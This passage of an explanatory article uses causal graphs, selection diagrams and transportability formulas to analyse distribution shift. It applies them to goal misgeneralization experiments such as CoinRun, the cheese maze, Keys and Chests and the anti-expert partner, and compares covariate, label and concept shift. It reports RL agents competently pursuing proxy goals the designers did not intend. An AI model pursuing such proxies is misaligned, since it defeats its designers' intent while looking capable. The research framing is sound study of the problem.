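Every New Yorker in the ordinary records has either both the drug and the trait or neither, and so recovers under either rule. The rules disagree only about people who have one without the other, and New York has no such people. Even a larger sample of the same records would therefore not distinguish the rules.

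### What completeness adds

The theorem above gives a sufficient condition, which Bareinboim and Pearl showed is also necessary for effects of the form P*(y | do(x)). If the do-calculus cannot produce a transport formula for such an effect, none exists under the diagram's assumptions, and researchers need new data or stronger assumptions. For example, Pearl and Bareinboim note that more effects become transportable if researchers assume that the influences on the outcome are additive.

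The 2013 paper also gives an algorithm, sID, that finds a transport formula whenever one exists. It splits the effect into factors and tries to get each one from the source experiment or from observational data on the target. When it fails, it returns the part of the graph that caused the failure. Pearl and Bareinboim's simpler procedure, which looks for S-admissible sets, can miss transportable effects.

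Graphical shortcuts to these results need some care. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) gives a counterexample to a published corollary about computing an effect from observational data in a single population. According to the corollary, the effect is computable exactly when the graph contains no *hedge*, a certain pattern of hidden common causes, for any subset of the treatments and outcomes. In the counterexample, the effect of setting two variables together is computable, although the effect of setting only one of them is not. The ID algorithm, which solves this single-population problem, is still correct.

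Bareinboim and Pearl state a corollary of the same form for transport. With a selection node at every variable, transport reduces to the single-population problem, so Shpitser's counterexample applies to their corollary too. Checking for a forbidden pattern among subsets of the treatments can therefore wrongly classify a transportable effect as non-transportable.

### Bounds when there is no exact answer

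An effect that is not transportable may still be *partially transportable*. Park and Lee use this term when the available information restricts the effect to an interval narrower than 0 to 1 and valid for every target that fits the diagram.

The simplest bounds need only ordinary records from the target:

P*(x, y) ≤ P*(y | do(x)) ≤ P*(x, y) + 1 − P*(x)

The intervention do(x) changes nothing for people who would take the treatment anyway, so their recoveries always count toward the total. We don't know how the others would respond, so the lower bound assumes that none of them would recover and the upper bound assumes that all would. In the hidden-trait example, half of New Yorkers take the drug and all of those recover, so the bounds are 1/2 and 1. The two possible rules for New York give these values, so no narrower interval would be valid.

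Information from the source can narrow the interval. In the version of the cholesterol example where health-conscious people both take the drug and eat well, the unknown quantity is the share of people who would reach low cholesterol if everyone took the drug. One sixth of the population takes the drug and has low cholesterol, and two thirds do not take it, so this share lies between 1/6 and 5/6. Combining it with the trial's figures of 90% and 50% puts the share who would stay healthy between about 0.57 and 0.83. Park and Lee use the same approach with several sources, taking each factor from a source that shares the relevant mechanism and bounding any factor they cannot get exactly.

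Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, apply the idea to predictors. They ask how large a predictor's error could be in any target that fits the source data and the selection diagram. For a binary cause and a binary outcome, cases fall into four response types: the outcome is always 0, always 1, the same as the cause, or the opposite of the cause. A model is then a list of probabilities for these response types and the values of the cause. The method searches for the list that gives the predictor the highest error in the target. The list must match the source data and give shared mechanisms the same probabilities in source and target. The resulting error is the tightest valid upper bound. For larger problems, they replace the lists with neural networks.

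Low error in the sources did not guarantee a low worst-case error in the target. In one simulation, a predictor had error rates of 1% and 4% in two sources but about 90% in the worst compatible target, because it relied on a variable with a selection node. In another, a predictor with source error rates of about 11% and 6% had a worst-case error rate of only 18%.

They also ran a test on images of handwritten digits. The task was to predict a label based on whether the digit was at least five. The digits' colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram had a selection node at colour. Ordinary training gave a worst-case error of about 95%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A method that repeatedly found the worst compatible target and retrained on data from it reached about 25%, which is the best possible. Only this second method had access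 to the selection diagram, so the comparison mostly shows how much a correct diagram helps.

### What the user has to supply

The user has to supply the graph, and Pearl and Bareinboim assume that both populations share it. The equations can differ arbitrarily between populations, and an equation's output need not depend on every input. The graph for the two-ended level therefore keeps the arrow W → C even though the wall does not affect the coin in deployment. The method does not cover pairs of populations in which cause and effect swap roles.

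The user also has to decide where the selection nodes go. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a single causal graph, and the language-test example shows why data alone may not settle it. In practice, it takes judgement. For *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, a study of treatments for opioid addiction, the team built its selection diagram from trial protocols, earlier literature, data and its own expertise, and authors with expertise in addiction medicine then reviewed it. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) develops a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets without a known graph.

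Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, object that selection nodes add structure to a model only to fit data from different populations into one larger system. They instead describe, for each mechanism, where it stays the same. This avoids the extra nodes and covers more kinds of data, but it still requires knowing which mechanisms are shared.

Finally, the data need enough overlap, as they do for the adjustment formula. The trial must have treated some people from every age group in New York. If the Los Angeles trial had enrolled only young people, it would provide their recovery rate of 0.8 but not the 0.4 for older people. Young people make up a quarter of New York, so they would contribute 0.2 to the recovery rate there. The other three quarters could contribute anything from 0 to 0.75. The researchers could therefore conclude only that the rate lies between 0.2 and 0.95,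 and enrolling more young people would not narrow that range.

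## The standard examples redrawn as causal graphs

The graphs below are reconstructions based on how Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues describe their environments, since neither group drew causal graphs for its experiments. Someone who chose other variables would draw them differently. In each graph, a selection node S points at whatever the researchers changed between training and testing. The arrows into the agent's action A depend on the policy and can usually be identified only from its behaviour after the change.

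### The two-ended level

The environment has the graph W → C → R ← A, with S → C. The coin-follower adds the arrow C → A, and the wall-follower adds W → A. The broken policy needs a variable not yet in the graph. If it memorised the training levels one by one, it must recognise each level by some detail L, such as the background pattern, which adds L → A. The deployment levels have new backgrounds, so the graph also needs S → L. The new backgrounds don't affect the coin-follower or the wall-follower, because both ignore them.

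For a policy that uses only the coin and the wall, the average deployment reward is

E*[R] = Σ P(w) P*(c | w) P(A = c | c, w)

with the sum running over both ends for w and c. The first factor is the same in training and deployment, the second comes from looking at deployment levels, and the third is a property of the frozen policy. The coin is at the wall in half the deployment levels, and a policy with a perfect training score picks the right end on all of those. The formula therefore reduces to 1/2 + q/2, where q is the probability that the policy picks the coin's end when the wall is at the other one. The coin-follower has q = 1 and the wall-follower has q = 0. Training contains no levels that bear on q, so the training records narrow the deployment reward only to somewhere between 1/2 and 1. For a policy that depends on the background, they don't narrow it at all.

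Suppose the designers randomize the coin's position in 2% of the training levels, with an independent 50% chance in each that it is at the wall. The coin is then away from the wall in 1% of all training levels, so the wall-follower still earns 0.99.

| Policy | Training | Training, 2% randomized | Deployment, coin at the wall | Deployment, coin at the other end | Deployment average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
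| Coin-follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-follower | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Broken policy | 1 | 1, if it memorises the randomized levels too | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The wall-follower and the broken policy have the same average deployment reward, although they score quite differently on the two kinds of level. Randomizing the coin lowers the wall-follower's reward by a hundredth and may not lower the broken policy's at all, because a policy can memorise an unusual level as easily as a usual one. The randomized levels still provide evidence about q, because about 100 of every 10,000 training levels would have the coin and the wall apart, and the designers could check what the finished policy does on those.

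### CoinRun

The two-ended level is a simplified version of a platform game called CoinRun. Let E be the end of the level, C the coin's position, L the layout of obstacles and enemies, A the agent's path, and R the reward. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. The graph is E → C → R ← A, with L → A because the agent has to react to obstacles. In training the coin is always at the end, so C = E. The test levels put the coin at a random reachable spot, so S → C.

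Every CoinRun level, including the test levels, ends on the right. Moving the coin therefore can't show whether an agent that ignores it is heading for the end wall or just heading right, so Langosco and colleagues tested this separately with a permeable wall. The coin can lie on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores it will sometimes pick it up by accident. In the two-ended level, the score of an agent that ignores the coin can be calculated from the rules of the game, but in CoinRun it has to be measured.

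Researchers measured the coin's influence on the agent's path, C → A, by making the coin invisible. This removes that influence but keeps the coin's influence on the reward, C → R. If an agent does no better with a visible coin than with an invisible one, its path doesn't depend on the coin. Shah and colleagues, who replicated the experiment, found nearly identical rewards in the two conditions. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, even when training had always put the coin at the end. Those agents may have depended weakly on the coin while also having a strong tendency to run to the end. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and the agents in the replication had a memory and trained on about 100 million levels instead of 100,000.

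Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with different shares of randomized levels. They counted an agent that died or got stuck on the training levels as a capability failure, and one that missed a randomly placed coin but reached the end as a case of goal misgeneralization. Randomizing just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing more reduced it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent it, which is a little stronger than the original wording. They also note that the original experiments did not include smaller shares.

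An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward on those training levels, or 0.2 points out of 10. This small loss was enough to change what most agents learned in CoinRun. In the maze game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of the levels to be distinguishing ones. Both games have a selection node at the object that carries the reward, so the diagram does not predict how much variety training needs.

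The replication instead varied the coin's position within the last part of every training level. Agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in testing. Shah and colleagues call this mild diversity, and the coin was never far from the end. But they sampled positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin could be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, and in about two thirds of the levels it was short of the end. By share of levels, this is far more randomization than 2%.

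### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. In testing, the cheese was at a random spot, but the mouse still went to the corner. Let G be the cheese's position and M the maze's layout. The graph is M → A → R ← G, with S → G.

In the two-ended level, the coin and the wall vary together in training. Here the cheese and the corner are both fixed. Two constants have no statistical correlation, so "spurious correlation" fits this example only loosely. More accurately, G has a single value in training, so the training data contain no record of what the mouse does, or what reward it would get, when the cheese is anywhere else.

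Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region of the upper right corner, and trained agents on regions of sizes from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed at random, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward. One possible reason is that heading for the corner and then looking around still works well when the cheese is always nearby, so each of these levels penalises the proxy only slightly.

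The experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar maze with the cheese usually in the top left corner. They tested each policy on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, changing only the cheese's position, which amounts to intervening on G and holding everything else fixed. Some policies reached the cheese in certain positions but not in others, so they did not divide neatly into those that went to the cheese and those that ignored it. The share of positions in which a policy reached the cheese rose with the share of distinguishing levels in training and with more advanced training methods. An arrow G → A means only that the cheese's position makes some difference to the mouse's path, so the graph has the same arrow whether a policy finds the cheese in a tenth of the maze or everywhere.

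### The yellow gem and the red line

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position. In testing, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to get there.

The kind of object, T, determines both its colour and its shape, so the graph is a fork, colour ← T → shape. Training has only one kind of object and the test mazes contain new kinds, so S points at T. In training, either feature could lead the agent to the goal, so a policy may have an arrow into A from colour, from shape, or from both.

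The reward is also ambiguous in this example. In training, "reach a line", "reach something yellow" and "reach a yellow line" all give the same scores. In the test mazes, an agent that goes to the gem gets no reward under the first rule and full reward under the second, while under the third no object in the maze gives any reward. The training reward therefore doesn't determine whether the agent did badly. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that this is goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. In the two-ended level, by contrast, the designers' reward rule still applies when the coin moves.

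In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why the agents favoured colour by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove this difference and got the same result with the first agent they trained. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most went to the gem, but several showed no preference, and all of them still reached an object efficiently.

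Their explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in red and green with no blue. An agent can find a yellow line using the red values alone or the green values alone, and training rewards both methods equally. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. This makes sense if some agents had learned to find the goal by its green values and others by its red values, since a green line doesn't show up in the red values.

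To test the idea, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered each a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice there accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line, a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers expected. One agent chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, which an account based only on colour values doesn't easily explain. In a graph that fits these results, the single variable "colour" becomes three, one for each set of values, and the random seed determines which of them has an arrow into A.

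A later experiment found the opposite preference, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes, and then retrained copies of each agent to reach another object, giving 108 agents. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The 24 objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training. The cross was the most influential shape and black the least influential colour.

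The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. For pairs they had left out of the fitting, the prediction was right about 90% of the time. Training did not require this consistency, since each training maze in these runs contained only one object. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, and when two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

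The gem experiment and this one have the same fork, with colour and shape both depending on the kind of object. Their results differ because the objects, the images and the training differ. The graph shows which features training failed to separate, but it has no variable for the order of training or for how easily a network learns a feature. These seem to determine which feature the agent uses.

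### Keys and chests

The proxy has a different role in Keys and Chests, where the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

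Let K be the number of keys the agent collects, N the number of chests in the maze, and O the number of chests it opens. The graph is A → K → O → R, with N → O. S points at N and at the number of keys available. Ignoring time limits, and assuming that the agent visits chests whenever it can open them,

O = min(K, N)

This equation is the same in training and testing. The training mazes in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work have 3 keys and 10 chests, so each key opens one more chest. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the first three keys open one chest each and the other seven open none.

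Collecting keys is therefore a real means to the reward, and K is a mediator between the agent's actions and its score. Giving the agent an extra key in a training maze would raise its reward by one chest. In the two-ended level, by contrast, the agent gains nothing by being next to the wall unless the coin is there too. The association between the keys and the reward is causal rather than spurious, but the size of the effect depends on N.

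The effect of collecting keys transports in the same way as the effect of a treatment between cities with different age mixes:

E*[R | do(K = k)] = Σ min(k, n) P*(n)

with the sum running over the possible numbers of chests. The designers know the rule min(k, n) because they wrote the game. Someone who had only the training records would have to estimate it, and would find no mazes in which the agent had more keys than chests. The records would fit the rule "each key is worth one chest" just as well.

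Collecting the extra keys mainly delays the agent. Langosco and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so if each of the seven useless keys took 20 steps to fetch, the agent would open the last chest 140 steps late and the reward would be worth about 0.87 instead of 1. The agent loses much more if the episode ends before it returns to the chests.

### The partner that visits the wrong spheres

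The agent in the sphere-visiting example comes from an earlier project, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022). The researchers wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching someone else take it, and didn't design the training to produce a proxy goal. At the start of each episode, the game draws a random cyclic order for at least four spheres. The agent earns 1 for its first sphere and for each correct next one, and loses 1 for each wrong one. The game accepts the order in either direction, so with five spheres a random guess is right one time in twelve. An expert bot with access to the order follows it, but sometimes disappears partway through, and the agent then has to continue from memory.

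Let Q be the hidden order, B the bot's route, A the agent's route and R the reward. The graph is B ← Q → R ← A, and the agent's policy adds B → A. The order is a common cause of the bot's route and of which routes earn reward. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong next sphere, so the distribution shift S acts on the bot's route (S → B). They also stopped the bot from disappearing, which is a second change to B.

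Following the expert through ten spheres earns 10. Following the anti-expert earns 1 for the first sphere and loses 1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8. The rule that determines the reward for a given route and order is the same in both cases. S points at the proxy here, whereas in the two-ended level it points at the coin, which carries the reward. S would also point at the proxy in the coin example if someone scattered the walls and left the coins where they were. An agent that depends on the proxy fails under either shift.

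The agent could have noticed the problem, because its observations include its past rewards. The penalties it has already received provide another path from the hidden order to the agent, Q → R → A at the next step. In training, its partner was either right or absent, so the agent had little chance to learn that a partner could be wrong. The project's researchers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which would produce episodes where following the partner does not mean visiting the spheres in order.

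### A changed view

Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down as their example of a capability failure. The graph needs a variable V for the agent's view between the true scene X and the action A, giving X → V → A. The flip changes how the view depends on the scene, so the graph also contains S → V. The reward still depends on the true scene and the agent's route, as in training. In slides on their CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues give a second example with S → V, in which changing the contrast of the images makes the agent fail to do anything useful.

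Both changes affect everything the agent observes, including the obstacles it has to get around, which may be why its skills fail along with its score. But the same diagram, with a selection node at the view, can also describe an agent that keeps its skills and consistently does the opposite of what the designers wanted. Suppose someone swaps left and right in the view of the two-ended level but leaves the controls alone. The coin-follower now runs to the end opposite the coin on every level and earns 0. It still picks an end as reliably as before, and its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of avoiding the coin. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralization as long as a little retraining could reverse its choices.

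### Shifts that the agent brings about

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the game between training and testing. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields give no reward themselves. The best policy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, then collect apples once the monsters are gone.

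The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are nearly always present for the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. After that, the trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are no longer useful. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields anyway, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour was somewhere between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had met situations without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

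The graph has to cover several time steps. Let H be the shields the agent holds and M the monsters left. At each step, the agent's action affects H at the next step, and H affects M at the step after that. M then affects how much a shield is worth. These equations are the same in training and testing, so S can only attach to the length of the episode. As with the keys, shields do help the agent score, and their value depends on another variable, but here the agent's own success changes that variable.

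This makes transport harder. The number of monsters left at step 100 depends on what the agent did in the first 99 steps, so records of a different policy would give the wrong weights. If the number depended only on the environment, the proportions found in the deployment levels could serve as weights, like the age mix in New York.

In a second grid, the agent's actions change the environment while it is still learning. It earns 1 for each tree it chops down, on a grid that holds at most 10 trees. New trees appear at a rate that depends on how many are left:

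| Trees left | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | between 4 and 5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | between 11 and 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | a million steps |

At first the agent is bad at chopping, so chopping better always increases its reward, and its experience is consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As it improves, it cuts down every tree in most copies of the environment and then gets almost no reward for a long time, before it learns to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues made it impossible for trees to grow back once none were left, the agent never recovered. Chopping affects reward directly, and it also affects later reward through the number of trees left. The second effect is negligible while the agent is bad at chopping.

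An agent can also create the correlation that misleads it. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding* and draw causal graphs for it. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent gets a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end, earning 1 for the right goal and losing 1 for the wrong one. The obvious solution is to remember the signal. But once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can choose the goal from its location and safely forget the signal.

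Let X be the signal, A the agent's first move, L its location near the end, and R the reward. The signal influences the location through the first move, so X → A → L, and it also determines which goal gives the reward, so X → R ← L. In training, being on the green path always means that the signal was green. If someone placed the agent on the green path by hand, the signal could have been either colour. Suau and colleagues define policy confounding as a difference in the expected reward, or the next situation, between observing the agent in a given state under its policy and setting that state by intervention.

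They tested the agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that relies only on its location then walks to the wrong goal. S points at L because the ice changes how the agent's location depends on its moves. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent attempts, first improved on the icy maze and then got worse as they settled into fixed paths. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of older attempts, kept doing well when the store held 100,000 experiences but not when it held 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agents' moves with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random moves weren't enough in another maze where the agent had to fetch a key.

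*Bad Habits* contrasts this with CoinRun, where the designers deliberately built the correlation into the training levels. *Breaking Habits* (2025) similarly distinguishes policy confounding from confounding in imitation learning, where the learner doesn't help create the correlation. Someone who inspected the T-maze before training would find no link between signal and location, because the link exists only in the records of an agent that already plays well.

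### The shapes that recur

Most of these examples fit one of four graphs. CoinRun appears twice in the table because its graph depends on what the agent is pursuing. If the agent is trying to reach the end wall, the wall is the proxy and the coin's position depends on it. If the agent is just trying to move right, the proxy is a direction that never varies.

| Graph | Examples | What training would have to include |
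|---|---|---|
| Goal and proxy vary together, through an arrow or a common cause, and S points at one of them | Two-ended level; CoinRun with the wall as proxy; anti-expert; Frozen T-Maze | Cases where they separate, such as a partner that is wrong |
| The goal has one value in training, and S points at it | Cheese in the corner; yellow line; CoinRun with moving right as proxy | Other positions or features, with a reward that is still correct for them |
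| The proxy lies on the path from action to reward, and its value depends on a variable that S or the agent changes | Keys and Chests; Monster Gridworld | Cases where more of the proxy is useless, such as spare keys or no monsters |
| S points at the agent's view | Upside-down view; changed contrast | Altered views |

The tree example is closest to the third graph, although there the agent's reward and its proxy come from the same act of chopping.

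A capability failure can occur with any of these graphs. A CoinRun agent that gets stuck behind an obstacle on a test level has the same selection diagram, with S → C, as one that jumps the obstacle and runs past the coin. The diagram shows what changed in the environment, but the two agents differ in how their paths depend on the obstacles and the coin.

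## Covariate, label and concept shift compared with goal misgeneralization

Selection diagrams classify a change of environment by the equation that changed. Machine learning has an older classification that uses only probabilities. It describes each case by its features X, which a model receives as input, and its label Y, which the model should predict. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

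P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Each standard category of shift is defined by a factor that changes and one that stays the same. The definitions and examples below come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

| Category | What changes | What stays | Usual causal direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Features cause the label | Patients in deployment are older than those in training |
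| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | The label causes the features | A disease is more common at a second hospital but has the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | Either | A new treatment protocol changes the outcomes of similar patients |

Definitions of concept shift vary. For example, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in P(Y | X) as concept shift, whether or not P(X) also changes.

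The causal directions follow from the assumption in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If the features cause the label, a new mix of features gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X). In handwriting, the label causes the features, because the digit a person means to write determines the image. A new mix of digits should leave P(X | Y) unchanged, but it will generally change P(Y | X).

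Suppose 80% of people with a disease cough and 20% of people without it do. If 10% of patients have the disease, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If half of patients have it, the probability is 0.8. The disease still causes coughing at the same rate, but a model that learned 0.31 now greatly underestimates the probability.

The categories can overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the covariate shift condition also holds under label shift when the features determine the label exactly. This happens in the two-ended level, where the coin's position determines the best action.

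### Shifts in the dynamics

Unlike a model's answers in ordinary prediction, a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect its next input, so the rule connecting actions to later situations can also change. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this kind of change, called a *dynamics shift*, between two environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The ice patch in the Frozen T-Maze is an example, because the same move from the same square can now take the agent to a different place.

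Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide a single step of interaction into five factors, with o for the agent's observation and r for the reward:

P(s) P(o | s) P(a | s, o) P(s′ | s, a) P(r | s, a, s′)

A shift can change the starting state, how the state produces an observation, how the policy runs (for instance, on hardware with lower numerical precision), the dynamics, or the reward rule. Moving the coin in the two-ended level or the cheese in the maze changes the starting state. Flipping the agent's view changes how the state produces an observation. The anti-expert partner, which visits the spheres in a wrong order, changes the dynamics if we treat the partner as part of the environment.

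Monster Gridworld fits this scheme less well. Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only when at least one factor changes. Lengthening the game from 25 steps to 200 changes none of the factors, unless the end of an episode counts as a transition. Shah and colleagues nevertheless say that the agent causes a distribution shift by destroying the monsters.

### Classifying the two-ended level

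Let Y be the best end to run to, which is always the end with the coin. The type of shift then depends on what the input X contains.

| Input | Distribution of inputs | Best action given the input | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | Levels with the two apart go from probability 0 to 0.5 | Always the coin's end | Covariate shift |
| Wall only | Half left, half right in both | The chance that the wall's end is best falls from 1 to 0.5 | Concept shift |
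| Coin only | Half left, half right in both | Always the coin's end | No shift |

Whether there is a label shift depends on how we describe the actions. If they are "run left" and "run right", each is best half the time in both environments, so there is no label shift. If they are "run toward the wall" and "run away from the wall", the best action is always "toward" in training but only half the time in deployment. P(Y) has then changed, while the levels where "toward" is best have the same distribution as before, so this is a label shift as far as the training data can define one. With both objects in view, it is still a covariate shift as well.

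The graph shows why adding or removing an input changes the category. Barboza and colleagues prove that if the mechanism of one variable changes but the label's mechanism does not, the label's distribution given its direct causes stays the same, while its distribution given causes upstream of the changed variable may change. In the two-ended level, the changed variable is C, which is the direct cause of the best action, and W is upstream of C.

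A change in the distribution of a hidden variable can change the expected reward for a given observation. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between driving policies using camera images, although the reward depends on the weather. If the mix of weather changes, each policy still works as well as before in a given kind of weather. But its expected reward given an image changes, because the same image now suggests a different mix of weather. In their simulations of similar problems, agents that reused the old image-based estimates kept losing reward at a steady rate, while agents that learned from scratch lost reward more slowly over time.

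Deng and colleagues work out the new mix of weather from the new images. They can do this because they assume that weather produces images in the same way in both environments. An agent that sees only the wall could not do the same for the coin, because the relationship between coin and wall has changed.

### Limits of importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the right answer for each input stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a learned rule may still need to change, because limited data can favour a simple function that fits well only where training inputs are common. The wall-follower's rule is such a function.

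The usual correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each training example's contribution by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the label (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026).

Say the coin is away from the wall in 1% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels. Each training level in that 1% gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The wall-follower's weighted training reward is then 0.99 × 0.505 = 0.5, which equals its average reward in deployment. Training on the weighted reward would therefore clearly favour the coin-follower.

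If separated levels are much rarer, the estimate becomes unreliable because a few examples, or even one, can dominate it, as *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes. With one separated level in 10,000, each separated level has a weight of 5,000. A training set of 10,000 levels contains no separated levels about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more otherwise. The coin-follower's true reward is 1, but its estimated reward would be 0.5, 1, or at least 1.5 in these three cases.

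In the original two-ended level, training has no separated levels, so their weight would be 0.5/0, with no example to apply it to. Every training level gets a weight of 0.5, which halves every policy's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. The weighted training loss equals the deployment loss if every case that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. If some cases cannot, the weighted loss underestimates the deployment loss for every classifier, provided the loss is always positive. Their alternative uses a small labelled sample from deployment. It weights the training data for the cases that training covers and learns directly from the sample for the rest. In the two-ended level, the sample would need to include separated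 levels marked with the correct end, which training lacked.

The standard way to measure concept shift is to compare each input's training label with its deployment label and average the difference. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this average can take arbitrary values when deployment contains inputs that never appeared in training, because those inputs have no training label.

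In the two-ended level, the training data fit two rules equally well: the coin's end is best, or the wall's end is best. We can call the change a covariate shift only because we know the designers' reward rule. Someone who had inferred the wall rule from the training data would call it a concept shift, because the right answer used to follow the wall and now follows the coin.

Chen and Xia propose pairing training inputs with nearby deployment inputs and comparing the labels within each pair. Their pairing keeps the total distance small, with a smoothing term that makes it unique. When the smoothing is slight, the two-ended level gives three possible answers:

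- If moving the wall counts as a smaller change than moving the coin, each separated level pairs with a training level that has the coin in the same place. The labels agree and the concept shift is about 0.
- If moving the coin counts as the smaller change, the labels disagree for half of the probability, so the concept shift is about 1/2.
- If both changes count equally, it is about 1/4.

The measure is well defined, but its value depends on the choice of distance, which amounts to deciding whether the coin or the wall matters more.

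### Different failures under the same shift

The same agent failed in different ways with the anti-expert and with the flipped view. To classify these two shifts, let the input be everything the agent has observed so far, including its own moves and past rewards.

When the partner is an anti-expert, the agent's record at first looks as it would in training, but following the partner is no longer the best action, so this is strictly a concept shift. Once the agent receives a penalty for following the partner, its record is one that training almost never produced, because the partner in training was always right or absent. From then on the change is a covariate shift.

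The flipped view may look unfamiliar immediately or only once the agent moves. In Wibowo and colleagues' example of the second case, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both situations, so single observations have the same distribution even though two mechanisms changed. The agent's movements can reveal the mirroring because they appear reversed. Training produced no records of reversed movements, so this too becomes a covariate shift.

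Both shifts therefore end up in the same category on the full input, although only the flipped view made the agent's skills fail.

The two-ended level gives a stronger result, because a single shift produces both failures. If the input includes the background pattern, and so covers everything the broken policy relies on, the wall-follower and the broken policy have the same P(X, Y) in training and the same P(X, Y) in deployment. Any category defined by those two distributions, however fine, must then classify both policies the same way, even though one is a case of goal misgeneralization and the other is a capability failure. Researchers have a related dispute over whether causal confusion, where a learner relies on a correlate of the right action, is anything more than covariate shift.

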